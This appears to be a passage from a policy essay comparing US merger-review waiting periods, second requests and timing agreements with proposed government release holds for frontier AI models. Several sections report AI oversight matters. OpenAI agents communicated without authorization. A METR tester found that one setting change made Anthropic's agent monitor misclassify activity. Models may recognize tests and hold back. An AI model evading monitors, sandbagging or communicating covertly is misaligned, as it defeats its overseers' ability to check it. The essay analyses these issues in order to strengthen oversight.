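Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia on 19 March 2026 to ask whether it had chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They argued that the licence would be worth less to other companies now that the engineers who would have improved the technology worked for Nvidia. In February they and Senator Ron Wyden had written to the agencies about the Groq deal and five others like it.

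Under the FTC's Rule 801.90, the agencies must disregard any device meant to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the deal. In the clearest cases, a buyer pays early and delays filing. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for options over Toshiba's medical business while a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon did not file until it was preparing to exercise the options. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each to settle. In the 1980s several investors had investment banks buy shares for them so that their own holdings stayed below the threshold. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed in 1988 to pay $750,000.

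HSF Kramer thinks the Nvidia deal was no violation because Nvidia was not hiding behind an agent, no second step was due to follow, and Groq stayed in business with its technology. The firm adds that companies may even price a deal just below the threshold specifically to avoid a filing, because the buyer really has acquired less than the threshold amount. This is probably the safer reading of the rule as the agencies have enforced it. FTC staff have described a broader test, based on whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Nvidia's reasons would matter under that test, but they are not public. Even if the deal was lawful, the senators' economic argument still holds, because a company can remove much of a competitor's strength without buying anything that the Act counts.

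### What would trigger an AI hold

An AI rule needs a threshold too, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that an earlier federal rule, California's failed bill SB 1047 and a current federal bill all use 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, much as a buyer knows the price of a deal. But developers can structure a training run to stay under the threshold, and more efficient methods produce the same abilities with less compute. Further training of a finished model can also add dangerous abilities with little additional compute. Under a rule like 801.90, as HSF Kramer reads it, a developer that deliberately stopped just short of the threshold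 would be in compliance.

The merger thresholds rise with the economy so that they do not cover ever smaller companies. A compute threshold might have to fall as training becomes more efficient, if the aim is to cover models that pose a given level of danger, or rise as computing gets cheaper, if the aim is to cover only the leading models. No published index tracks either change as simply as national output tracks the size of the economy.

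Company revenue is easier to verify, and California's SB 53 of 2025 uses it alongside compute, placing its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the model, and a new laboratory with billions from investors and no product would fall below the threshold. The company-size test in merger law has had the same problem. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought shares in the American company Koppers through a newly formed partnership. The partnership had no regular balance sheet, so it counted as too small to file. Beazer later paid $760,000 to settle. SB 53 closes that route by counting the revenue of affiliated companies, but this doesn't solve the problem of start-ups.

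Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of cyber ability instead. This measures the danger most directly, and a developer cannot avoid coverage by training more efficiently. But a developer may not know whether the order covers a model until the government has tested it, so the government has to do part of the examination before anyone can tell whether the examination period has begun. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before training ends. She would publish the categories of ability that matter, and perhaps a simple compute or capability screen, but keep the detailed tests secret.

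The two kinds of trigger would work better in sequence. A low compute threshold could determine which developers must file a short notice, and a capability test during the first wait could determine which models need a longer review. Merger review works this way, with a crude size test to determine which deals must be filed and a judgment about competition to determine which get a second request. A low threshold would also give developers fewer opportunities for the behavior Wollmann found, if most of them could expect to get through the first stage quickly.

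### How long an evaluation takes

Thirty days is enough for most mergers because the agencies only have to decide whether to investigate, and they can issue a second request for deals that need more review. Under the order, the entire examination has to fit within the thirty days.

There is little public evidence on whether they can. OpenAI's limited rollout of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request lasted two weeks, by De Mooy's account, but any testing may have taken a different amount of time. She says it was unclear when the waiting period had started, what could have extended it and what would have happened when it ended. The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. De Mooy proposes annual figures on the number of models reviewed and the length and outcomes of the reviews, which would give AI policy something like the HSR annual report.

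OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized communication in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to this gap of about two months inside a company with full access to its own systems. This is a single case, and nobody was working to a deadline in May, so a team looking for trouble might have recognized the problem sooner. Still, it shows that examiners can see a warning sign well within thirty days and fail to understand its significance.

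A paper published in October proposes that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the "time to check", which is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed beforehand. The team needs a defined list of tests because research into a model could otherwise go on forever. Developers would also commit in advance to what a review must settle before they take the next major step.

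Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about "review debt", the unresolved findings that a developer carries from one model into the next, than about any other measure. They don't claim that a model is safe if checking takes less time than building, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. They expect companies to manipulate both times, for instance by recording a late start to building, and want an outside supervisor to keep the records eventually.

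The paper's proposal does not fit easily with a statutory deadline, because a developer would wait until the review was complete, whereas a merger waiting period ends whether or not the staff have finished. But the published review times would help a legislature decide how long a waiting period should be. If thorough reviews regularly took fifty days, a thirty-day rule with release by default would let most models out before their reviews were finished, and Warner's 45 days would also be slightly too short. At present the lengths in the bills are guesses, and an initial period of thirty days with a possible extension is safer than a single fixed period of any length.

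### When the model keeps changing

A merger filing describes a particular purchase, and for share purchases the FTC's rules limit how much more the buyer may acquire. A buyer that has filed and crossed the $133.9 million threshold can generally keep buying shares in the same company for five years, until its holding reaches the next threshold of $267.8 million. Then it must file and wait again. These thresholds are easy to apply because anyone can add up the value of the shares.

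AI developers have no such unit because they retrain models after release, change the safeguards, and connect the models to new tools. If every change required a new thirty-day wait, a developer that updated a model monthly could never release the current version, and security fixes would have to wait too. If no change required one, a developer could pass the review with a weak version and add the dangerous abilities afterwards. Gottheimer's test of substantial modification lies between these extremes, but someone still has to define it.

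A compute limit on later training would be simple, but it would miss the changes De Mooy describes, which take little compute. It would be better to rerun a fixed set of tests on each significant update and require a new filing when the scores rise by more than a stated amount. The scores should be compared with those of the last version the government examined, much as the merger rule looks at total holdings. Otherwise, a developer could make a large change in many small steps without filing again. Developers could release security fixes immediately, with the tests run afterward.

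A model can become more dangerous even if its weights never change, because users learn to get more out of it. De Mooy notes that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together, which a review of one model may not reveal. A cleared AI filing should therefore expire, as a merger notification does. The merger limit applies only to deals that have not closed, but an AI limit would have to cover models already in use. When clearance expired, the developer of a hosted model could submit it for new tests while customers kept using it. An expiry date would achieve very little for published weights.

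## Second requests and the stopped clock

The agencies send a second request to each of the companies in about one eligible merger in fifty. The last part of the waiting period starts only when the companies have answered, however long that takes. Lawyers call this tolling, which means stopping a legal clock until some event occurs.

In his Georgetown University course notes, *Merger Antitrust Law*, Collins (2025) compares a second request to a subpoena but points out that the companies do not have to obey it. If they never answer, the waiting period never ends and they cannot lawfully close the merger, so the agency doesn't need a judge to enforce the request.

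### What the agency asks for

Collins (2026) reprints the Justice Department's model second request of December 2025 in *Merger Antitrust Law*, the next year's materials for the same course. The request has more than fifty numbered items, and staff include many of them only where they suit the industry. A company has to hand over price quotes, sales call reports and records of the customers it won and lost. For every bid it made or considered in roughly the past three years, it must give the customer, the price and terms, the ranking of the bids and the winner. It must quantify each saving it expects from the merger and explain why it could not save the money some other way. Other items cover the cost of moving the product by rail and truck, databases of workers' pay, and contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor. The department also asks what harm a delay would cause, which gives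 it evidence of the harm its own review might do.

These requests start out broad partly because the staff know little when they write them. According to the FTC guide that Collins reprints, the staff often have only the filing and what else they could read in the first thirty days, and may not know how the company is organized. The company's lawyers then meet the staff to narrow the request. They negotiate which employees' files the company must search (these employees are called custodians) and which dates the search must cover. The staff may also look at a sample of the sales data before the company extracts all of it.

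Sometimes the staff think that one question could decide the case, such as how easily a new competitor could enter the market. They may then offer a "quick look", in which the companies answer that question first. If the answer settles the matter, the agency ends the waiting period and the companies don't have to answer the rest.

The Justice Department revived a version of this on 23 July 2026, according to MLex's *US DOJ resumes targeted HSR merger reviews, publishes model timing agreement* (2026). Companies that choose the new option promise to wait longer than the law requires, and they produce "priority" documents first. The department then closes the investigation, narrows the request or insists on full compliance (Faegre Drinker, 2026). It promises to decide about five weeks after the priority production, according to the law firm Dechert's quarterly report on merger reviews, *DAMITT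 Q2 2026* (2026). But the department alone decides which issues have priority. The limits on custodians and depositions now vary from case to case, which Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* describes as trading certainty for flexibility.

If the company and the agency can't agree on the scope of a second request, the company can appeal to a single official inside the agency. Under the Justice Department's published procedure, the company must appeal before it claims to have complied, and must delay that claim until the appeal ends. Appealing an excessive request can therefore lengthen the wait, which probably discourages appeals.

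### Substantial compliance

When a company thinks it has answered the second request fully enough, it certifies substantial compliance. The waiting period ends thirty days after both companies have complied. For a cash tender offer, it ends ten days after the buyer alone has complied. The ten-day rule also covers sales by bankrupt companies under section 363(b).

Neither the Act nor the FTC's rules define substantial compliance. Collins writes that the agencies have sometimes taken it to mean full compliance except for insignificant gaps, even where the missing documents would be expensive to find and of little value as evidence. If agency staff reject a company's certificate of compliance, they tell the company what they think is missing. At the Justice Department, the company can then appeal, in no more than ten double-spaced pages, to a deputy assistant attorney general who is not directly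 responsible for the recommendation on the deal. If the dispute continues, the agency can ask a federal court to extend the waiting period.

No court has ruled on what "substantial compliance" means. The nearest case came in 2005, when Blockbuster was attempting a hostile takeover of a rival video chain, Hollywood Video, and the FTC went to court over Blockbuster's compliance. Blockbuster was in a hurry and wanted a quick hearing. After it filed its brief, the FTC settled for a short extension that fitted Blockbuster's timetable. This account comes from Collins, Blockbuster's lead lawyer, who wrote the brief. Most companies compromise much earlier, because the officials they would be fighting are about to decide whether to challenge their merger.

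Companies can also time the certificate tactically. *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter in a manual for merger lawyers, advises them to consider whether certifying will force the staff to decide before they have read the material, and whether that pressure will help or hurt. Unless the companies agree to wait longer, the staff must prepare their court papers and get a decision from the agency before the waiting period ends.

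Lying is much riskier than arguing about gaps. In 2011 Nautilus Hyosung Holdings agreed to plead guilty to obstruction of justice for submitting false documents in a merger investigation.

### A worked calendar

Suppose two companies file on Monday 1 March 2027. The first waiting period would end on 31 March, at 11:59 p.m. under the rule in *Merger Control 2026* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026). But the agency issues second requests that day, and both companies comply on 1 September.

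| Event | Date in 2027 | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies file | 1 March | 0 |
| Agency issues second requests | 31 March | 30 |
| Both companies comply | 1 September | 184 |
| Waiting period ends | 1 October | 214 |

The companies took 154 of the 214 days, or 72% of the wait, to answer. If both had complied on 1 June, the waiting period would have ended on 1 July. If one had complied in June and the other in September, it would still have ended on 1 October.

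For a cash tender offer filed on the same day, the first waiting period would last until 16 March. If the buyer complied with a second request on 1 September, the final ten days would run out on Saturday 11 September, so the waiting period would end on the next working day, Monday 13 September.

The length of the wait depends mostly on how quickly the companies respond, but the agency decides how much they have to produce. Its staff can use those 154 days to interview customers, take testimony and read documents as they arrive, so the final thirty days are only the end of a much longer investigation.

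### How long investigations take

ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, argues in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) that American merger reviews have become far too slow. Citing Dechert, it says significant investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, compared with 8.1 months from 2011 to 2016.

Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) confirms the 12.3-month average, which covers 16 investigations that ended in 2025. The median was 11.6 months. The investigation of a deal between Safran and RTX lasted more than 23 months. Dechert counts an investigation as significant if the deal required an HSR filing and the investigation ended with a consent order (a settlement with the agency), a complaint challenging the deal, an official closing statement, or the companies' abandonment of the deal, provided the agency issued a press release about it.

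The definition excludes investigations that the agency closes without an announcement. There may be many of these, since the agencies issued second requests in 41 investigations in fiscal 2025. The evidence is mixed on whether these are shorter. Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* gives an average of 14.6 months for investigations that closed without agency action in the third quarter of 2025, longer than for those that led to enforcement. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that the average for investigations that ended without a press release fell to 7.9 months in the fourth quarter. These quarterly averages rest on few cases and can vary widely. Akin Gump also found that announced investigations averaged more than twelve months in 2025, the highest average in about thirty years.

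Dechert starts counting when the companies announce the deal, not when they file or receive a second request. Its figures therefore include the weeks spent preparing the filing, any extra time the companies promised the agency, and settlement negotiations, so they can't be used to work out how much of a long investigation was due to the agency. They also don't measure legal fees or the number of documents produced.

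The association blames the slowdown mainly on the Biden administration, which it accuses of using delay to deter mergers. Dechert's figures only partly support this. The average during Trump's first term was already 11.2 months, so if 8.1 months is the right starting point, about three of the four extra months were added before Biden took office. Reviews have since become shorter, according to Dechert, averaging 9.9 months for the nine significant investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 and 9.2 months for the second quarter.

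### Who is responsible for the delay

A slow review can end a deal even if the agency never objects to it. The clearest example from ACT | The App Association is the data company Verisk's agreement to buy the software company AccuLynx. The companies abandoned the deal on 29 December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the date in their contract. The association attributes the deal's failure to delay alone.

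But an unfinished review does not prevent a closing, because the final thirty days run out whether or not the staff have finished. Verisk and AccuLynx must therefore have been still waiting for the thirty days to end, in a dispute over compliance, or bound by a promise to the FTC. The association does not say which, and who was at fault depends largely on the answer. The companies had also chosen the contract date themselves.

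Agency officials put much of the blame on the companies. Mondaq's *No Games in Merger Review* reports that Assefi, an official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warned companies not to "play games with documents and data" after a second request. He was concerned about altered documents and companies that strategically hand over material late in the investigation. Mondaq's *3 Takeaways From US Antitrust M&A Activity in Q3 2025* reports that the division has also set up a "Comply with Care" task force to deal with delay, abuse of legal privilege and the destruction of chat messages.

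Companies can answer faster, as the officials say, but not when a request covers years of files from dozens of employees. The Justice Department's change of policy suggests that the requests and the negotiations over them had become too heavy. According to the law firm Morrison & Foerster, the negotiations were so burdensome that more companies were complying in full without promising extra time. The heavy demands had therefore begun to hurt the department too, because it then had only thirty days to review everything those companies had sent.

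### What an AI examiner would ask for

Outside testers of frontier models usually work through an API, which lets them send requests to a model and see its responses. They learn little about how the developer trained the model or what it does inside the company. Two papers propose much deeper access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe independent audits of a developer's safety and security. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose placing evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Neither paper is about release holds, and Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss the risks of developers' internal use of AI. But together the papers are close to a draft of what an AI second request would contain.

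The examiner would want a version of the model without its safeguards. A public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a poor result in a hacking test may mean only that the model refused the task. A user who bypassed the safeguards would still get the underlying ability. METR and SecureBio, another testing organization, have already worked with versions that lack safeguards.

Examiners would also need the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes while working through a task) and logs of its actions. These can show whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because it recognized the test and held back, although a trace may not fully account for how the model reached its answer. Training records would show what the developer taught the model and how it changed during training. Brundage and colleagues add to this list the model's internal workings, records of how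 the company allocates its computing power, and the documents behind its safety decisions.

Staff interviews would help the examiner make sense of all this. Engineers know which safeguards are new, which alarms they ignore and which tests they skipped, much of which may not be written down. Finally, the examiner needs enough computing time to run the tests. A developer could supply the right model and still make the review useless by allowing only a few tests a day.

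METR has tried this kind of access twice. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have struggled to find this weakness.

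The other attempt followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both visits produced useful findings, but on narrow questions. If one person needs three weeks to examine part of one monitoring system, thirty days is short for a full review unless the examiner has a large team or a short list of questions.

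The examiner and developer would also have to narrow an AI request, but they could do it differently. Merger lawyers try to settle the scope near the start. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators ask for more as they go, and would require developers to give a specific reason for any refusal. This suits testing better, since an examiner often does not know what to ask for until the first results arrive. In a compulsory hold, someone outside the examination team would have to rule on refusals within a few days, or a single dispute could use up much of the review period.

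### Access as compliance

Once a merging company has delivered its documents, the agency has copies and the company's main task is over, but an AI developer has to keep providing access to its model. It could meet every requirement one day and cut the examiner's computing capacity the next. A certificate of compliance should therefore state that the examiner has working access to the listed systems, records and staff, and that the model under test is the one the developer plans to release. Only days when the access worked would count toward the hold. The examiner should also have to raise any objection to a certificate within about a week, so that it could not raise a defect on the last day to gain more time.

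The statute would still have to specify how much access is enough. Brundage and colleagues offer a possible scale in their four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but can rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. The researchers recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general, describing it as the best of current practice, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

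A statute could list the access needed for one of these levels and treat a developer as compliant once it had provided all of it. This would be clearer than the merger standard. But at the levels feasible today, the examiner would still have to take some things on trust, so the statute would need heavy penalties for false certificates.

The merger formula of thirty days after compliance would work badly for AI. Merging companies often need months to collect documents, and the agency investigates in the meantime. An AI developer already has the model and the logs and might be able to open them to an examiner within days, so the thirty days would be nearly the whole investigation. The examiner would also set most of the pace, so developers would need more protection from government delay than merging companies do. A longer fixed period, perhaps sixty or ninety days from the start of working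 access, would address both problems better than an open-ended wait followed by thirty days.

### Questions that arise during testing

Merger investigators also find new questions in the documents they receive. But they can issue a second request only during the first waiting period, so they cannot keep extending the wait with new requests, which Hutchinson had feared in 1976. They can still demand testimony or documents by other legal means, but this does not extend the wait.

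New questions are harder to avoid in AI testing. During their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to ask how the company had assembled the data they were analyzing, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues count this flexibility among the main benefits of working on site. They recommend assessments with no end date, and reviews of flexible length where that is not yet possible. This makes sense for a standing arrangement that does not delay a product, but a release hold that lasted until the examiner had no more questions could continue indefinitely.

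A hold could allow follow-up questions without letting each one extend the deadline. The developer would have to answer within a few days, and any days it was late would not count toward the hold. If a test produced an alarming result that needed weeks of further work, the examiner could ask a judge or an official outside the team for a single extension, and would have to show the result. This rule is weak when early signs of danger are faint. An examiner who had seen only the messages that OpenAI's engineers misjudged in May might not have persuaded a judge.

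More time does not always produce better evidence, because the developer may keep changing the model while the examiner tests it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. During a release hold, the developer could freeze the version under review or report every change to it. Freezing it would keep the results valid, but the developer would need a quick way to fix any security flaw the examiner found.

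## Timing agreements and refiled notifications

Many companies wait longer than the Act requires. As Collins notes, the FTC office that runs the program holds that nobody can change the statutory waiting periods by agreement, so staff who want more time must get it another way. Before a second request, the buyer can withdraw its notification and file it again, which lawyers call pull-and-refile. After a second request, the companies can sign a timing agreement, a contract not to close until some time after the statutory wait ends.

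### A second thirty days

Section 803.12(c) of the merger notification rules (eCFR) lets a buyer refile without paying a new filing fee if the deal has not changed materially. The buyer must withdraw before the first waiting period ends and before the agency issues a second request, then refile by the close of the second business day after withdrawing. It must also update the documents about the deal, certify the form again and supply a new affidavit. The seller does not have to do anything, according to the FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025).

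The two companies in the earlier example filed on Monday 1 March 2027, so their first waiting period would end on Wednesday 31 March. If the buyer withdraws that day and refiles on Friday 2 April, the thirtieth day is Sunday 2 May, so the new period ends on Monday 3 May and the staff gain 33 days.

Without the refiling, staff who still had one open question on 31 March would have to issue a second request or let the companies close the deal. The FTC says refiling has sometimes let staff decide that they did not need a second request, and can at least help narrow one. It adds that refiling guarantees nothing, and gives no success rate. A rate would be hard to interpret, because Collins says staff usually suggest refiling when they have tentatively concluded that the deal is harmless and only need time to finish their interviews. Many of these deals might therefore have avoided a second request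 even without the extra month.

In the invented deal, the wait lasted 214 days with a second request on 31 March. If the buyer refiles and the agency then lets the deal through, the wait lasts 63 days. If the second request comes anyway and takes as long to answer, the wait lasts 247 days. On these figures, a buyer otherwise certain to get a second request shortens its expected wait by refiling if the chance of avoiding one is above about 18%. This may explain why companies accept the suggestion to refile even when staff promise them nothing. Lee (2024) reports in *In Antitrust Climate, Deal Attys Face More 'Pull And Refiles'* that antitrust lawyers were seeing more requests to refile in 2024.

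Federal Register (2013) describes the rule as formalizing an existing informal procedure, and the commissioner who dissented from other parts of the rule did not object to this part. A buyer can use the free refiling only once. But in a 2005 exchange, before the rule, FTC staff seem to have accepted that a company could pay a second fee, file again and then get another free refiling. If that is still right, the practical limits on repeated first waiting periods are the fee and how long the companies are willing to wait.

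### What the model agreements require

Both agencies publish a template for timing agreements. The FTC's *Model Timing Agreement* (2019) is a letter between the companies and the agency's staff, and states that it does not bind the commissioners. The DOJ's *Model Timing Agreement* (2026), published in July, includes an option to produce priority documents first.

| Clause | FTC model | Justice Department model |
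|---|---|---|
| Earliest closing | 60 to 90 days after both companies comply | 60 days after both companies comply |
| Notice before certifying compliance | 30 days | None, but documents and data are due in stages beforehand |
| Notice before closing | 30 days | 14 days |
| Custodians | A negotiated number of priority custodians, whose files come first | A negotiated list, to which the department may add a set number |
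| Depositions of company staff | No limit | A negotiated limit |
| If the agency sues | No closing until the fifth business day after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, or a later date set by the court | No closing until the tenth day after a judgment that permits it |

If the companies in the example complied on 1 September, the statutory wait would end on 1 October. The Justice Department's model agreement would hold them until 31 October. The FTC's would hold them until at least 1 November, or until 30 November if the wait were ninety days. The FTC calls its range a benchmark and says staff may need more than ninety days in complicated industries.

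Besides the promise not to close, both models also delay closing by restricting when a company can certify compliance, which it must do before the final statutory period can start. Under the FTC's model, the companies must wait ten days after signing to give notice that they will certify, then wait another thirty before certifying. With the sixty days that follow, at least a hundred days pass between signing and closing. The companies must also hand over the priority custodians' files thirty business days, or about six weeks, before certifying. The Justice Department wants nearly all documents thirty days before certification and the most detailed sales data forty-five days before.

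Notice periods have grown too. According to Mondaq's *Message from the Editors*, the FTC often accepted ten days' notice before it published its model timing agreement. Staff use the notice to prepare a recommendation and schedule meetings. The FTC warns companies not to announce a closing date they cannot meet, because staff would have to act as if closing were imminent.

In return, companies mainly get limits on custodians, since each additional custodian means another set of files for lawyers to review. The Justice Department's earlier model agreement capped custodians at 20 per company and depositions at 12, according to National Law Review. The 2026 version leaves both numbers blank. It also lets the department add custodians until 20 days after the companies comply, and a company then has 15 days to produce the added custodians' documents.

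Another clause in the 2026 model may help companies more than the custodian limits do. After a company certifies compliance, department staff have twenty days to identify anything missing. The company has five days to supply it or dispute the point, and the department then has seven days to issue a formal notice or lose the right to object. A company that signs learns within about a month whether the department will contest its certification, which the Act does not guarantee. But if the company has to produce more material after a formal notice, the sixty days start again when it does.

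The FTC's model timing agreement also postpones every date by one day for each day that a lapse in government funding closes the agency. The companies therefore wait longer because of a shutdown they did not cause.

### Why companies sign, and what happens if they break the promise

A company that refuses to sign a timing agreement can close sooner if nobody sues, but refusing makes a suit more likely, because staff must then decide within the final thirty days. The FTC says companies that limit its time may lose their chance to meet senior officials and commissioners, who will be busy with the recommendation. Jones Day (2019) adds that an agency may be less willing to narrow the second request, cap depositions or commit to finishing by a given date. Collins, who has seen the consequences from the companies' side, says the agency may "enter litigation mode" and threaten to stop discussing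 the merits or a settlement.

The sanctions for breaking a timing agreement are weaker, and neither model agreement sets a penalty. If a company misses one of the deadlines, later dates generally move back by the same number of days. If it closes after the statutory wait but before the promised date, it does not violate the Act, according to Collins, so the daily fines for closing during the waiting period do not apply. The agency could still sue to undo the merger, and might sue for breach of contract. The companies' lawyers are probably deterred more by having to negotiate their next deal with the same officials, who will be reluctant to accept another promise after being deceived once.

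The FTC's rules do give a timing agreement one legal effect. Ordinarily, companies whose waiting period has ended can cancel their deal, revive it within a year of that date and close without refiling. But if they have signed a timing agreement and then announce in a securities filing that the merger is off, their notification lapses, and they must refile and wait again to revive the deal. The rules thus treat the review as unfinished even though the statutory waiting period has ended.

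### Flexibility or a fictional limit

Supporters of these bargains can argue that Congress set short periods for very different kinds of deals, and that companies and staff should be free to add time where a deal needs it. When the FTC (2023) proposed its longer form, it called the deadlines for the initial review "extraordinarily short". The agency has an interest in saying so, but Collins, who has represented merging companies, also thinks the final period is rarely long enough for staff to finish and give the companies a real chance to argue their case. Refiling fits this argument because it adds about a month and may spare a company with a harmless deal many months of document production.

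The opposite view is that the statutory limit has no real force because staff control what happens to a company that relies on it. The clauses that delay certification support this view, as does the FTC's refusal to treat ninety days as a maximum. So does the complaint by two FTC commissioners, Phillips and Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*, that the agency was failing to make decisions even when negotiated timing agreements ended. They were Republicans criticizing an agency under Democratic leadership, in a year of record filings. But they also said that the Justice Department was handling the same surge within the statutory time. If so, the FTC's delays came at least partly from how it was run, and the extra time that companies agreed to did not fix them.

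Companies do sometimes refuse to sign timing agreements, and Morrison & Foerster observed that more of them were doing so. The evidence therefore does not support the word "fictional". The Justice Department's 2026 offer looks partly like an attempt to get companies to sign again. Collins sees little reason to accept the offer. Companies that sign give up the right to ask a court to declare that they have complied, which he considers their main source of leverage in a dispute. Blockbuster got a quick settlement in 2005 because it was willing to litigate whether it had complied. Collins also says that the department will accept a promise of extra time, often thirty days, without the other clauses.

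The statutory date is therefore mainly a fallback for companies if the talks go badly. It is most useful to companies with a strong case and the money to answer a second request in full, and least useful to those that hope to settle. A yearly count of the agreements signed, with the days promised in each, would show how often the fallback matters. The average length of investigations cannot show this because it does not separate the promised days from the rest.

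### The GPT-5.6 release

In late June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners. It released them to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July.

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was not due until 1 August, so the two sides had no finished procedure to follow. The early access in the order comes before trusted partners receive a model, whereas partners were already using the GPT-5.6 models during the two-week delay. The delay affected only public release, and how long government testers had the models beforehand cannot be inferred from it.

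Neither side published terms, so the release on 9 July might mean that the examiners were satisfied, that an agreed period had run out, or that OpenAI had decided it had waited long enough. Outsiders also could not tell who in the government could have ended the preview early.

A short letter based on the Justice Department's model timing agreement would have settled most of this. It could have named the officials in charge, set the earliest date for public release and required OpenAI to give a few days' notice before releasing the models. It could also have postponed the earliest release date by one day for each day OpenAI was late in giving the testers access, and kept the tests secret. OpenAI's customers would have known when to expect the models, and the next developer to receive such a request would have had a precedent.

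A written agreement would have done less to correct the imbalance between the two sides. A merging company can turn down a timing agreement and rely on a date set by Congress, but OpenAI had no such date. No statute required it to wait, so it could legally have refused on the first day, but in the same month the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. A developer that has seen this will probably agree to a request for fourteen days, and might agree to ninety. Written terms would make such a request easier to see and criticize, but the length of the hold would still depend on how much the developer feared the government's other powers.

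A statute should set the basic length of a release hold before allowing agreements to extend it. It should also cap the total extension, since the FTC's experience suggests that staff will treat any benchmark as a starting point. The government could publish a model agreement, as the antitrust agencies do, and could also publish the number of days each developer has promised.

### New versions during a hold

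Pull-and-refile restarts the waiting period for a deal that has not materially changed. An AI developer might want the same option if examiners were nearly finished and needed a few more weeks with the same model. It would not need a restart under Senator Warner's bills, because the developer can choose a later release date. One voluntary restart would be useful if the hold instead ran from the date of submission. A second restart should require approval from someone outside the examination team. Otherwise, staff could keep asking for restarts that a developer did not dare to refuse.

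When a developer submits a different version of the model during a hold, some changes have to restart the clock. Otherwise, the examiners could spend the hold testing a weaker version than the one the developer plans to release. But if every change restarts the clock, the developer has a reason not to fix flaws that the examiners find. Suppose a 45-day hold begins on 1 March and ends on 15 April. On 10 April the developer retrains the model to stop it from giving users instructions for a particular cyberattack. A full restart would move the end of the hold to 25 May, and the developer might leave the flaw alone until after release to avoid the forty-day delay.

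The Justice Department's model agreement treats late material in two ways, and an AI rule could do the same. If a company is late with an added custodian's documents, the dates move back by the number of days lost. If it has to repair a deficient response after certifying compliance, the full sixty days start again. For AI, a narrow safety fix could add a short fixed period, perhaps ten days, for examiners to repeat the tests the fix might affect. In the example, the hold would then end on 25 April. A new base model, or further training that adds abilities, would restart the full hold.

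The developer should not decide alone which kind of change it has made, because even a fix described as narrow can change how a model behaves elsewhere. The developer could submit both versions with a record of the training between them, and the examiner could have three working days to order a full restart, with written reasons. If the examiner missed that deadline, only the ten days would apply. Three days is enough to compare the two versions on automated tests, but some dangers take weeks to find. The short extension should therefore be available only when the developer can prove that it left most of the model unchanged.

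## Closing a deal after the wait ends without clearance

Once the waiting period ends, merging companies not bound by a timing agreement may close their deal even if the agency is still investigating it. Lawyers call this closing at risk. The companies are acting lawfully, but nobody has approved the merger. Under section 18a(i) of title 15, the agencies can still challenge the deal "at any time" under the other antitrust laws, whatever they did or failed to do during the wait. If they win, a court can break up the combined company.

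Early termination of the waiting period is not approval either. The U.S. Code (2017) requires the agencies to publish a notice that neither intends to act "within such period", which means only the waiting period. In practice, though, challenges after closing have been "extremely rare", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021).

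### The warning letters of 2021

On 3 August 2021 the FTC announced that it had begun sending standard letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. The FTC said it used the letters to remind companies that its investigation remained open, that it might later find the deal unlawful, and that those who closed anyway did so "at their own risk". It blamed a surge in filings. According to WilmerHale's *The FTC’s New “Warning Letter” in Merger Reviews* (2021), the agencies had processed more than 2,400 transactions in the first nine months of the fiscal year. The letters went to companies whose deals still worried the staff near the end of the first thirty days. The staff could have issued a second request instead, but that would have required far more work from both sides.

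Lawyers disagreed about how much the letters mattered. Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* noted that the FTC was technically repeating what the law already provided, and Paul, Weiss thought the letters did not in themselves make a challenge more likely. But before 2021, according to National Law Review, companies almost always knew by the end of the wait whether a federal challenge was coming. A buyer who received a letter knew only that the staff had concerns, not how serious they were or when the staff would decide. Davis Polk (2021) advised buyers to consider asking for protection in the merger contract, and expected sellers to resist.

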